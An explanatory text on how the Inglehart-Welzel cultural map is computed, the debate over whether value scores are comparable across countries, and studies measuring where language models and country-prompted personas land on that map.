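| Indicator | What the respondent answers | Answer that raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| **Traditional to secular-rational** | | |
| Importance of God | Scale from 1 to 10 | Not important |
| Abortion | Never to always justifiable | Justifiable |
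| National pride | Very proud to not at all proud | Not proud |
| Respect for authority | Whether more of it would be good, bad or neither | Bad |
| Autonomy index | Which qualities children should learn at home | Independence and determination, not obedience and religious faith |
| **Survival to self-expression** | | |
| Happiness | Very happy to not at all happy | Very happy |
| Petitions | Has signed one, might do so, or never would | Has signed |
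| Homosexuality | Never to always justifiable | Justifiable |
| Trust | Most people can be trusted, or one has to be careful | Can be trusted |
| Postmaterialist index | The two most important of four national goals | Free speech and more say in government |

Only some of the ten questions measure values in Schwartz's sense. Happiness is a feeling, and signing a petition is an action. They are included because their national averages rise and fall with those of the other items. Other questions would serve as well or better. According to Inglehart, the belief that men make better political leaders than women correlates at 0.86 with the survival end of the axis across societies, while distrust of other people correlates at only 0.56. Of these two, only trust is among the ten, so a persona's views on women in politics do not affect its position on the map.

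### From answers to coordinates

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) recomputed the map in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, following the World Values Survey's instructions. They used 393,536 interviews held between 2005 and 2022 from the Integrated Values Surveys (IVS), which merge the World Values Survey with the European Values Study. Several later papers on personas use the same computation.

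The analyst first puts the ten answers on a common scale. For each question, the analyst subtracts the average over all respondents from each answer and divides the result by the standard deviation. If a quarter of respondents worldwide think most people can be trusted, a trusting answer becomes +1.73 and a distrustful one −0.58.

The second step, principal component analysis, looks for a few numbers that summarize all ten answers. A component is a weighted sum,

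PC = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₁₀*a*₁₀,

where *a*₁ to *a*₁₀ are a respondent's standardized answers. The analysis chooses the weights that make this sum vary as much as possible between respondents, on the condition that the squared weights add up to 1. Questions whose answers rise and fall together get large weights, because they reinforce each other in the sum. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first. Tao and colleagues also applied the surveys' weights at this step.

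These components are hard to interpret because many questions contribute to both. The third step, varimax rotation, turns the two axes, keeping them at right angles, until each question correlates strongly with one axis and weakly with the other. These correlations are called loadings, and the rotation maximizes the variance of their squares. Suppose happiness has loadings of 0.5 and 0.5 on the two components, and national pride has loadings of 0.5 and −0.5. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives happiness a loading of 0.71 on one axis and 0 on the other, and does the reverse for national pride.

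Rotation changes which directions on the map get names, but not where countries sit relative to each other. Without rotation, the main axis would run roughly from the map's lower left to its upper right, from poor countries to rich ones. Inglehart defends rotation as one of several legitimate choices, depending on what the researcher wants to explain. The distinction between survival and tradition therefore depends partly on the analysts' choice.

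The fourth step rescales the two scores to the units of the published map:

*z*₁ = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38 (survival to self-expression)

*z*₂ = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01 (traditional to secular-rational)

A country's position in a survey is the weighted average of these scores over its respondents. Tao and colleagues averaged each country's positions across all its surveys since 2005, so their target is somewhat out of date for a country that has changed quickly.

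To place a model, researchers standardize its answers with the human averages and standard deviations and apply the human weights. Suppose a persona's answers give PC1 = 0.5 and PC2 = −0.4. Its coordinates are

*z*₁ = 1.81 × 0.5 + 0.38 ≈ 1.29

*z*₂ = 1.61 × (−0.4) − 0.01 ≈ −0.65

If its country is at (0.20, 0.30), the straight-line distance between them is

√((1.29 − 0.20)² + (−0.65 − 0.30)²) ≈ 1.44.

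That is about as far as the United States was from Finland in 1999–2001. The persona is too far to the right and too low, so it overstates self-expression and tradition. The distance alone would not show this, because a persona with the opposite errors would get the same score.

A short distance can also be misleading, because the map reduces ten answers to two numbers. A persona that is too happy and too hostile to homosexuality can end up in the same place as one that gets both right, since the two errors move it in opposite directions along the same axis.

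Evasive answers cause a different problem, because a model that avoids taking sides would look strongly secular, whatever country its persona came from. Most people in the world are proud of their country and consider God important, so a neutral answer to those questions counts as secular. Inglehart and Welzel calculated that someone who chose the midpoint of every scale would be at about (−0.09, 1.48) on the 1999–2001 map. The nearest society is South Korea, half a point away.

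### Placing a country and placing a person

Inglehart and Welzel found that the two dimensions explain more than 70 per cent of the variance in national averages on the ten indicators. Tao and colleagues analysed individual answers, and their two components explained 39 per cent. Both figures can be right because individual answers also vary for personal reasons. One devout man may be unhappy because he has lost his job, and another may distrust strangers because someone robbed him. These reasons largely cancel out in an average over a thousand people, leaving what the country's people have in common.

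A simplified example with two questions shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a quarter of the variance in each answer lies between countries and the rest within them, and the two answers correlate at 0.8 across national averages but at 0.1 among people in the same country. Across all individuals, the correlation is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1, or about 0.28. With two questions, the first component explains (1 + *r*)/2 of the variance, where *r* is the correlation, so it explains 90 per cent of the variance for national averages and 64 per cent for individuals.

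The ecological fallacy is the assumption that a pattern among countries also holds among individuals. Happier countries tend to be more tolerant of homosexuality, but this doesn't mean that the happier people within each country are the more tolerant ones. A developer who builds personas by moving all five self-expression answers up or down together would reproduce the pattern among countries, but each persona's answers would be far too consistent.

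Individuals are also much more spread out than countries. Inglehart and Welzel draw the typical spread within a country as a small oval, although they accept that an individual Italian can fall anywhere on the map. The rescaling formulas suggest a larger spread. Statistical software usually gives component scores a standard deviation of 1 across all respondents, which the first formula turns into 1.81 on the horizontal axis. The 64 societies surveyed in 1999–2001 had a standard deviation of only about 1.1 on that axis. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) placed generated personas on the map one at a time, and they too covered a much wider area than countries do.

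One persona's distance from its country is therefore weak evidence of how well it represents someone from there, since many real citizens are just as far away. A single persona also can't give the average answer to some questions. For example, it has to say either that most people can be trusted or that they can't, while the country's average might be 25 per cent of people saying they can. The fair comparison is between the average of many personas and the country's position.

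Averages for large groups within a country are a more reasonable target. In the 2005–2007 surveys, university-educated Americans were 2.5 times as far from university-educated Germans as from other Americans. Giving an American persona a university degree should therefore move its average position much less than changing its nationality to German.

### How the map compares with Schwartz's values

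Schwartz started from what individuals want and asked which wants conflict, while Inglehart and Welzel started from differences between societies and asked how they change as countries develop. A Schwartz profile is therefore better suited to describing one person's priorities, and the map to comparing countries or following them over decades. Researchers disagree about whether either gives scores that are strictly comparable across countries.

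At the country level, the two frameworks overlap considerably. One dimension of Schwartz's theory of cultures, set out in *Values*, runs from embeddedness (valuing social order, tradition and obedience) to autonomy. Dobewall and Rudnev (2014), in *Common and Unique Features of Schwartz's and Inglehart's Value Theories*, found that this dimension tends to lie along the map's diagonal, from cultures that combine traditional and survival values to those that combine secular-rational and self-expression values. Across 47 countries, rotating the map's scores 27 degrees clockwise maximizes the correlation between autonomy and self-expression, at 0.82. After this rotation, the map's other dimension is almost unrelated to Schwartz's remaining contrast, between hierarchy and mastery on one side and equality and harmony on the other.

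Among individuals the overlap is much smaller. Beckers, Siegers and Kuntz (2012), in *Congruence and Performance of Value Concepts in Social Research*, gave 762 Germans the PVQ, a postmaterialism index and Welzel's scale of self-expression values. The index and Welzel's scale both correlated positively with universalism and self-direction, and negatively with security and with a combined measure of tradition and conformity. No correlation was above 0.4, so a person's score on one measure accounts for at most 16 per cent of the variation in another. The sample came from a self-selected online panel with many young people and students, and Welzel's scale mixes questions from both of the map's axes, so the exact figures may not hold for the map or for other countries. In an earlier analysis by Welzel, self-expression values correlated with Schwartz's altruistic and individualist values only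 in countries where self-expression was common.

Beckers and colleagues also tested how well each measure explained other attitudes. Age, sex, education, religiosity and similar characteristics explained 31 per cent of the variation in hostility to foreigners. Adding postmaterialism raised this to 35 per cent, while adding Schwartz's values instead raised it to 58. For attitudes to assisted dying and other end-of-life questions, Welzel's scale did better than Schwartz's values (29 per cent against 25). The scale includes a question on abortion, but leaving it out made little difference. A Schwartz profile would therefore help a persona predict opinions on immigration more than a postmaterialism score would.

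The map's largest gap is self-enhancement, the values of power and achievement. Neither postmaterialism nor Welzel's scale covers them, and none of the map's ten questions measures them directly, so a ruthlessly ambitious persona and a modest one could share the same coordinates. Schwartz's questionnaire also has gaps. It has no questions about whether a person is happy, trusts strangers or has ever signed a petition, so a persona could match a Ghanaian's ten values exactly and still answer such questions as a Swede would.

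Schwartz's values and the Inglehart-Welzel map don't cover some moral differences. For example, two people may value fairness equally, but one thinks everyone should get the same and the other thinks those who contribute more should get more. Greco and colleagues used a separate 36-item questionnaire on moral foundations, which measures each of these ideas of fairness, along with care, loyalty, respect for authority and purity.

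## Whether value scores can be compared across countries

Researchers who score personas from several countries against survey results assume that the survey questions work the same way in each country. This assumption can fail if, for example, a translator chose a stronger word in one language, so that two populations with identical values get different averages. A questionnaire has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. Schwartz's questionnaire has this property only partly, and researchers disagree about whether the questions behind the cultural map need it.

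### Two countries that use a scale differently

Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, imagines two countries whose people support an idea equally and rate their agreement with it from 1 to 4. If they used the scale in the same way, both countries would average about 3.5. But people in the first country prefer extreme answers, so nearly all of them choose 4, while people in the second prefer moderate answers and choose 3. The averages differ by almost one point, nearly a third of the scale's range, even though both populations support the idea equally.

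Sokolov accepts that real differences in answering style between countries are often small. Translation errors, sampling methods and the choice between an interview and a written form can also shift a whole country's answers. Surveying more people doesn't remove this shift, because it affects everyone in the country. Centring removes a shift that raises or lowers every item equally, but it can't correct the error from a single badly translated item.

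### Same structure, same loadings, same intercepts

The usual test assumes that a person's answer to an item depends on an underlying value in a straight line:

answer = intercept + loading × strength of the value + random error

The loading is how much the answer rises when the value gets one unit stronger, and the intercept is the expected answer when the value's strength is zero. The table shows how people in three invented countries answer one item, using the same two strengths of the value in each country.

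| Country | Intercept | Loading | Answer at strength 2 | Answer at strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |

Configural invariance, the weakest level, requires only that the same items measure the same value in every country. All three countries could meet it, which would show that the value has the same structure in each, but researchers still couldn't compare any scores.

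Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, as in countries A and B. The two people are two points apart in both countries, so researchers can compare how strongly the value is associated with age or with opinions on immigration. They can't compare averages, because a 4 in B expresses the same commitment as a 5 in A. Comparing averages requires scalar invariance, which means the intercepts must be equal as well.

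To test for these levels, researchers fit one statistical model to all the countries at once. They force the loadings to be equal across countries, then the intercepts, and check how much worse the model fits each time. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index, which has a maximum of 1. Schwartz and Cieciuch accept a basic model if the index is at least 0.90, and each further restriction if the index falls by no more than 0.01. They also set similar limits on other measures. Some researchers settle for partial invariance, which requires equal loadings and intercepts for at least two items per value.

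### Results for Schwartz's questionnaire

Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing Values Back In*, tested the 21-item version on 39,596 people in 20 countries, using the first round of the European Social Survey (ESS). Factor analysis can separate seven values in this version, including three merged pairs: power with achievement, conformity with tradition, and universalism with benevolence. After they let a few items count towards a second value, the fit index was 0.91. It stayed at 0.91 when loadings were held equal across countries but fell to 0.82 when intercepts were held equal. Researchers can therefore compare across these countries how the seven values relate to other attitudes, but they can't compare all the averages.

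Value scores can be more comparable within smaller groups of countries. Denmark and Spain reached partial scalar invariance once researchers allowed different intercepts for five items, on modesty, proper behaviour, equal treatment, loyalty and success. Spaniards then gave security 0.91 points more importance than Danes did, and power and achievement 0.42 points more, while Danes gave hedonism 0.40 points more. If a model's Danish and Spanish personas gave security equal importance, they would fail to reproduce a difference that the survey supports fairly well.

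The result also depends on which countries are in the test. Davidov (2008), in *A Cross-Country and Cross-Time Comparison of the Human Values Measurements*, repeated the test on the second round of the ESS. Even configural invariance failed when all 25 countries were tested together, and metric invariance held only after he reduced the set to 14. In each of 19 countries, he established scalar invariance between the two rounds, although ten needed changes to the model. A change in one country's average over time is therefore easier to interpret than a gap between two countries.

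The WVS included Schwartz's values in its fifth and sixth waves, but with only one item per value. Researchers can't run this test on a single item, so anyone who compares personas with those data must assume that the items are comparable across countries.

Longer versions of the questionnaire produce scores that are more comparable across countries, partly because having more items makes it more likely that at least two will work the same way in each country. According to *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, the 40-item version reached scalar invariance between Poland and Germany for every value except stimulation. In *The Cross-National Invariance Properties of a New Scale*, Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014) tested the 57-item version in eight countries and found scalar invariance across nearly all of them for 10 of the 19 values.

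A more lenient analysis of the same answers, which allowed small random differences in loadings and intercepts, supported comparisons for all 19 values. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the samples were volunteers, mostly women, with between 201 and 547 people per country, and the researchers had left out nine weak items. It is also uncertain how large the differences can be before they distort comparisons. According to Sokolov's later *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy*, early simulations suggested that a variance of up to 0.05 was acceptable, but newer ones suggest that ranking countries accurately may require 0.01 or less.

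In the largest test of the 57-item version, on 49 cultural groups, Schwartz and Cieciuch found metric invariance for almost all the values. They didn't expect scalar invariance, which is rare with so many groups. Metric invariance probably isn't enough to compare the order in which groups rank their values, though they argue that it is. If the intercepts of the power items are half a point lower in one language, power can rank lower in that country even if people there want it as much as people elsewhere do. Benevolence and power are usually so far apart that such a shift wouldn't reverse them, but it could easily reorder self-direction, universalism and security, which often have nearly the same average. It could also distort rank correlations between a persona and a country.

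Researchers can also adjust the averages. *How to Obtain Comparable Measures for Cross-National Comparisons* applies a technique called alignment (unrelated to AI alignment) to seven rounds of the ESS. Alignment estimates national averages while letting loadings and intercepts differ somewhat between countries. These estimates would be a better standard than raw averages for comparing personas from several countries, provided researchers analyze the personas' answers with the same statistical model.

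### The dispute over the cultural map

Alemán and Woods (2016) tested the map's two dimensions on WVS data from 1981 to 2014 and concluded that, for the most part, the scores are comparable only among a few rich Western societies. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, Rudnev (2016) recalls attempting a similar test earlier. His models never reached a solution because the questions worked too differently from country to country.

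Sokolov tested a successor to the map's horizontal axis, Welzel's index of emancipative values. It has twelve questions in four groups:

- autonomy: whether children should learn independence and imagination, and not obedience
- choice: whether divorce, abortion and homosexuality are acceptable
- equality: whether women should have the same access as men to education, jobs and political leadership
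- voice: whether free speech and having a say should be priorities

Sokolov divided the world into ten cultural zones. In every zone, at least one question had a loading that was very weak, statistically insignificant or negative, so the index lacked even configural invariance. The three questions on choice, however, reached approximate scalar invariance across all the WVS countries. Two of them, on abortion and homosexuality, are also among the map's ten questions, and their national averages are among the safer standards for judging a persona.

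Welzel and Inglehart replied that critics were applying the wrong test. In a reflective measure, such as a set of arithmetic questions, one underlying trait causes all the answers, so the answers should correlate. In a formative measure, the items add up to the thing of interest and needn't correlate. A decathlon score, for example, is a fair summary of ten events even if the best sprinters are poor at the shot put. In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016), Welzel and Inglehart treat their indices as formative measures of whole societies and judge them by how well they predict other things. Sokolov quotes their figures: across some 100 countries, the indices explain 60 to 80 per cent of the differences in economic development, cultural heritage and institutional performance. In *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel (2016) complains that scholars who insist on internal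 coherence often reject measures with strong links to such outside variables.

*Non-Invariance?* (Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues, 2021) also argues that when nearly everyone in a country is at one end of a scale, arithmetic leaves little room for answers to vary together. Suppose 2 per cent of people in one country accept abortion, 10 per cent accept divorce, and everyone who accepts abortion also accepts divorce. The two yes-or-no answers correlate at 0.43. If 46 per cent accept abortion and 54 per cent accept divorce in a second country, again with complete overlap, the correlation is 0.85. The factor loadings would differ too, even though people in both countries might understand the questions in the same way.

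Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, answered that methods for ordered answers already deal with this problem. These methods estimate the correlation between the opinions behind the answers, which in this example would be close to 1 in both countries. Sokolov had used one of them, so limited scales are unlikely to explain all his results. Limited scales also can't easily explain the negative loadings, because a lack of room weakens a positive correlation but doesn't reverse it. Welzel's side responded in *Against the Mainstream* with what it calls a mathematical proof that non-invariance is an artefact of large differences between group averages on closed scales. The argument about arithmetic shows that a failed test doesn't prove people understood the questions differently, but it also provides no evidence that they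 understood them alike.

The claim that the indices are formative is weaker. Sokolov points out that if the next survey dropped one group of questions, researchers would probably use the other three to estimate a country's emancipative values. They wouldn't do the same for a decathlon without its running events, because the events define the score. Welzel and Inglehart's theory also depends on individuals, since economic development is supposed to bring democracy by changing what people value and how they act. Even a formative index needs comparable questions, because a mistranslation that shifts answers to one question also shifts the total.

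Their strongest evidence is that the indices predict so much. Sokolov found that emancipative values correlate at 0.83 with effective democracy across about 60 countries, which an index made of noise wouldn't do. But the three questions on choice correlate with effective democracy at 0.81 on their own, so the success of the whole index doesn't show that all twelve questions work. Meuleman and colleagues object that such correlations already assume comparable scores. Errors that affect a whole country can also inflate the correlations. When Sokolov corrected the choice scores for measurement error, their correlation with willingness to fight for one's country weakened modestly, from −0.50 to −0.44, but he couldn't make the same correction for the other nine questions because they failed the basic test.

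Sokolov later accepted that another WVS measure, of authoritarian ideas about democracy, is formative, and that researchers can check it by how it relates to other variables. This approach is therefore less controversial in principle than in its use for emancipative values. But a strong correlation across many countries doesn't validate the position of any one of them. If a poor translation moved Ghana a few tenths of a point on the map, the correlations would hardly change, but every Ghanaian persona would have the wrong target. Alemán and Woods's results suggest that this risk is greatest outside the rich West.

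### Why countries and people can show opposite patterns

Even if country averages were comparable, it would still be an ecological fallacy to infer patterns among people from patterns among countries, because the two can be opposite. In this invented example, three people in each country rate the importance of power and humility.

| Country | Power | Humility | Average power | Average humility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
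| X | 5, 4, 3 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Y | 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |

Within each country, the people who care most about power care least about humility. Yet when people in one country care more about power on average than people in another, they also care more about humility.

Schwartz expects something like this in reality. When Davidov and colleagues modelled individuals' answers in the ESS, they had to give the item on being humble and modest a negative link to power and achievement. In Schwartz's theory of cultures, however, humility goes together with power, authority and wealth, because a hierarchical society expects people to accept unequal roles, whether they command or obey.

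That theory has seven orientations. *Testing Schwartz's Model of Cultural Value Orientations in Europe* (Dülmer, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023) presents them as opposing answers to three problems that every society faces.

| Problem | One answer | The opposite answer |
|---|---|---|
| How separate a person is from the group | Intellectual autonomy (following one's own ideas) and affective autonomy (seeking pleasure and excitement) | Embeddedness (keeping to tradition, order and shared goals) |
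| How to get people to work together | Egalitarianism (equals who cooperate voluntarily) | Hierarchy (unequal roles with fixed duties) |
| How to use people and nature | Harmony (accepting and preserving the world) | Mastery (directing and changing it) |

Researchers can measure the orientations with the same questionnaire by averaging the answers of a representative sample. Schwartz takes this average to reflect what the society encourages.

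Dülmer and colleagues tested both theories together on 361,269 ESS respondents, separating differences within countries from differences between them. Among individuals they found the same seven values as before. Between countries they found only five orientations, because they could not distinguish hierarchy from mastery or the two kinds of autonomy from each other. Even these five overlapped considerably. Embeddedness correlated at 0.91 with the combination of hierarchy and mastery, so countries that put more weight on tradition, conformity and security also tended to put more on power and achievement, although tradition and achievement are well apart on the circle of individual values. The test supports analysing countries and individuals separately more than it supports exactly seven orientations, and some researchers question whether societies need their own set of values at all.

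### Giving a persona its country's average profile

Making every persona from a hierarchical culture both domineering and humble would be a mistake, because the two values can characterize a society without occurring together in its members. A country's average is also a poor guide to any one person. For five of the 21 items in Dülmer and colleagues' data, including both on self-direction and both on stimulation, differences between countries accounted for at most about 5 per cent of the variation. Knowing that a persona is Spanish therefore gives a developer almost no information about how adventurous it should be.

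Some checks on personas don't require value scores to be comparable across countries. A researcher can compare Spanish personas with Spaniards who answered the same questions, even if those questions measure something different in Denmark. The personas should answer in Spanish with the survey's own wording, because otherwise an effect of the translation would look like an error in the model. Claiming that a model represents Swedes better than Ghanaians does require comparable scores, because the distance between personas and respondents has to be on the same scale in both countries.

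The evidence for Schwartz's values better supports comparing countries on how values relate to other variables than on average value scores. A researcher could test whether universalism predicts opinions on immigration as strongly among Polish personas as among Poles, and whether the strength of that relationship differs between Polish and Portuguese personas in the same way as between Polish and Portuguese people. This requires each country's personas to vary in their values rather than all share the national average.

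## Telling a model which country it comes from

Naming a country in the prompt is the simplest way to give a model a persona. How much it helps depends on where the model falls on the cultural map without a named country. Researchers therefore place each model on the map twice, first when it answers as an average person and then when it answers as someone from a specific country, such as Jordan or Finland.

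### Where models land when the prompt names no country

Tao and colleagues tested five models that OpenAI released between 2020 and 2024, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on the ten questions behind the map. Each prompt began "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question", then gave the question and told the model to reply with only a number or an option. Small changes in wording can alter a model's answers, so the team used ten versions of the opening, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen", and averaged the resulting positions. (GPT-3 got only one version, because OpenAI withdrew the model before they could try the rest.)

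All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 points from Finland and 0.45 from the Netherlands, but about four points from Jordan, Libya and Ghana. Every model leaned towards self-expression values. Their positions on the vertical axis varied more, with no trend from older to newer models.

Other developers' models lean the same way. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Michalak and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models, and all five landed close together on the self-expression side. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) tested twelve models, including four from China and AceGPT, a model adapted for Arabic. Ten fell in the self-expressive half of the map. The other two could not be placed because they refused too many questions. Llama 3.1 would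 not answer on homosexuality or abortion under any of 30 wordings, and AceGPT would not answer on national pride.

Claude Sonnet 4 answered 55 WVS questions on which countries differ widely, five times each. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough usable answers, its answers fell outside the range of averages for 90 countries. For example, it rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 for justifiability, while the most accepting country averaged 9.02. A great many people in that country almost certainly answer 10 too, so Claude's answer is still within the range of human opinion.

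### How exact a model's position is

Nguyen and Ahmad wrote ten openings in each of three tones: neutral, friendly and combative. Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 map units, but Qwen2.5-3B by no more than 0.11. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings. On average, the friendly and combative tones pushed models further towards self-expression and secular values, so the neutral wording did not cause the models' lean in that direction.

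To find out whether differences between models exceed this instability, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated a ratio for each model and question:

(spread across repeated runs + spread across rewordings) / spread between models

Suppose one model's answers have a standard deviation of 0.5 between runs and 1.0 between wordings, and the average answers of different models have a standard deviation of 1.2. The ratio is (0.5 + 1.0) / 1.2 = 1.25, so the model varies more across runs and wordings than models typically differ from each other. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases.

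Adding the two spreads makes this a strict test. If the spreads are independent, a common alternative is to combine them as √(0.5² + 1.0²), which gives 1.12 in the example and lowers the ratio to 0.93. A smaller share of answers would then count as unreliable. Even so, a model's coordinates mean little without a margin of error.

A model's position on the map also depends on how researchers read its answers. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) placed PaLM, a Google model from 2022, by the probability it gave to each answer option. With one wording per question, the smaller version of PaLM was at 0.85 on the horizontal axis and 0.29 on the vertical. Johnson then averaged over several paraphrases and corrected for the model's bias toward certain options, such as "very important", by dividing each option's probability by its probability without a question. This moved the same model to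 0.64 and 0.78, where it appeared considerably more secular but was still in the region of Spain and Luxembourg.

### What the country's name changed

For country prompting, Tao and colleagues told the model that it was an average human being "born in Jordan and living in Jordan", and did the same for the other 106 countries and territories. They left the rest of the prompt unchanged. The table gives the average distance between each model's position and the country's.

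| Model | No country named | Country named | Countries brought closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 78% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71% |

The method worked best for some of the countries furthest from the default. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and its distances from Switzerland, Luxembourg and Andorra rose from under 0.6 to more than 2.2. Its distance from Taiwan rose from 2.40 to 3.94. A company that added the user's country to every prompt would have made GPT-4o a much closer match for Jordanian users but a much worse one for Finnish users.

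GPT-4o's average error of 1.57 is also large by the standards of social science. When Inglehart and Welzel predicted a society's position from its economy and history, they were off by half to three quarters of a point. GPT-4o was at least twice as far off, though the comparison is rough because they used an older version of the map.

### Searching for a better instruction

Abels and colleagues described the persona's values instead of its nationality, using answers to the map's ten questions. Eren and colleagues kept the nationality and used DSPy, a programming framework that optimises the wording of prompts, to search for a better instruction to go with it.

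The search needs a starting instruction, some training countries and a score, which here was the average distance on the map. A second model, the proposer, writes alternative instructions. The software gives each one to the model under test, has it answer the ten questions for each training country, and calculates the distances. The team tried two search methods:

- COPRO keeps the best instruction so far, shows the proposer earlier attempts with their scores, and asks for new variations. It repeats this for several rounds.
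- MIPROv2 starts from a more varied set of instructions and can add worked examples. It tests them on small batches of countries and uses the scores so far to choose which combination to try next.

An instruction could score well on the training countries through hints that help only them. To guard against this, Eren and colleagues divided the countries into five groups, optimised the instruction on four and measured distances on the fifth, then repeated this until every group had been tested. The last two columns below show these held-out results, with the large model GPT-OSS 120B as proposer. The hand-written prompt was only "You are a citizen of" followed by the country's name.

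| Model | No country named | Hand-written prompt | COPRO | MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 1.16 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 3.09 | 2.01 | 2.25 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.70 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.86 | 1.36 |

Naming the country helped every model, so Tao and colleagues' main result extends to models from other developers. Searching automatically for a better prompt helped less reliably. MIPROv2 beat the hand-written prompt for four of the five models, but COPRO did so only for Llama 4. The team also tried a much smaller proposer, and across both proposers and both search methods, the optimised prompt won in only 8 of 20 combinations. Four of those wins were on Llama 4. For Llama 3.3, the hand-written prompt, which was five words and a country's name, beat every optimised prompt.

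The search also optimised the same distance that the team later used to evaluate the results. Errors in individual answers can cancel out on the map, so comparing each of the ten answers with the survey would be a better test.

### Newer models and the distance that remains

Daryani and colleagues tested four models from 2026 on 40 countries. They asked each model what share of "a population of adults" would choose each answer, then asked the same about a named country. On their map, the average country is 0.40 from the centre. The map uses different units from Tao and colleagues', so distances on the two maps are not comparable.

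| Model | Distance, no country named | Distance, country named | Error towards self-expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.49 | 0.18 | +0.04 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.55 | 0.19 | +0.09 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.62 | 0.24 | +0.12 |

Naming the country removed 61 to 71 per cent of the distance, compared with 35 per cent for GPT-4o in Tao and colleagues' test. Better models probably account for some of this improvement. Asking for percentages instead of forced choices, such as whether to trust strangers, may also have helped.

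The newer models still tend to move too little towards a country's real position. Three of the four placed countries too far towards self-expression, which is also the direction of the usual default. Claude also made countries too similar, with a spread on the vertical axis only 65 per cent of the real one. Qwen's spread on the horizontal axis was 77 per cent of the real one, while Gemini and GPT showed no clear compression. Errors varied more between countries than between models, from 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five countries with the largest errors.

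Naming a year as well as a country barely changed how well the models matched the latest survey, and it did not reliably produce a historical persona. For ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction over about two decades, the models reproduced between 45 and 68 per cent of the typical change. Six other countries had reversed direction, and the four models reproduced the reversal in four of 24 cases.

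### Answering for a user, as a persona or about other people

A country can enter a prompt in more than one way. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared these three, shown here for Kenya:

- User: "I am from Kenya."
- Persona: "Answer as if you are from Kenya."
- Prediction: "How do you think someone from Kenya would answer?"

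They put 101 WVS questions to four models for 13 pairs of language and country, such as Arabic with Jordan and Spanish with Mexico. A fourth prompt used the language without naming a country. For each prompt they calculated

gain = distance of the default answer from people's answers − distance of the new answer from people's answers

The default is the model's answer to the English question with no country named. Distances run from 0 to 1, and a negative gain means the prompt moved the model's answers away from those of the people it was supposed to match.

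| Model | Language only | User | Persona | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The prediction prompt did best for every model except Claude, which scored nearly the same with all three country prompts. With GPT-5.4 and Gemini, the prediction prompt beat the persona prompt in all 13 pairs. Gemini gave no usable answer to about a fifth of the questions under the prediction prompt, so its score there covers fewer of them.

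The advantage of prediction may be larger than measured, because every prompt ended by telling an unsure model to choose the option closest to "your view", which suits a persona but conflicts with a request to predict someone else's answer. The result suggests that a model can have more information about a country's opinions than it uses when it plays a person from there. Prediction therefore suits a researcher who only needs a national average, but one who needs a character to interview still needs a persona.

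The gains are small partly because Wedgwood and colleagues compared a single model answer with a whole population's answers. If a country divides evenly between yes and no, either answer is 0.5 away from the response distribution. For GPT-5.4, prediction reduced the average distance from 0.34 to 0.27, and some of the remaining distance reflects disagreement among people that no single answer could match.

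Results for the user prompt are harder to judge. Someone who mentions being Kenyan has not asked for a typical Kenyan's opinion, so a model that barely changes its answer may be behaving as the user wants.

Results also varied by topic. With the prediction prompt, GPT-5.4 gained 0.187 on questions about religion and science, more than twice its overall gain. It did worst on trust in institutions, where it greatly overstated Indians' trust and missed China's unusually high trust. The cultural map includes the importance of God but no question about confidence in institutions, so a persona could do well on the map and still misrepresent what people think of their courts or government.

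### Changing only the language

Even if models absorbed each population's values from text in its language, translating the question would not always be enough to elicit them. Tao and colleagues point out that countries with different values often share a language. A question in Spanish, for example, doesn't specify whether the model should answer like a Mexican or an Argentine.

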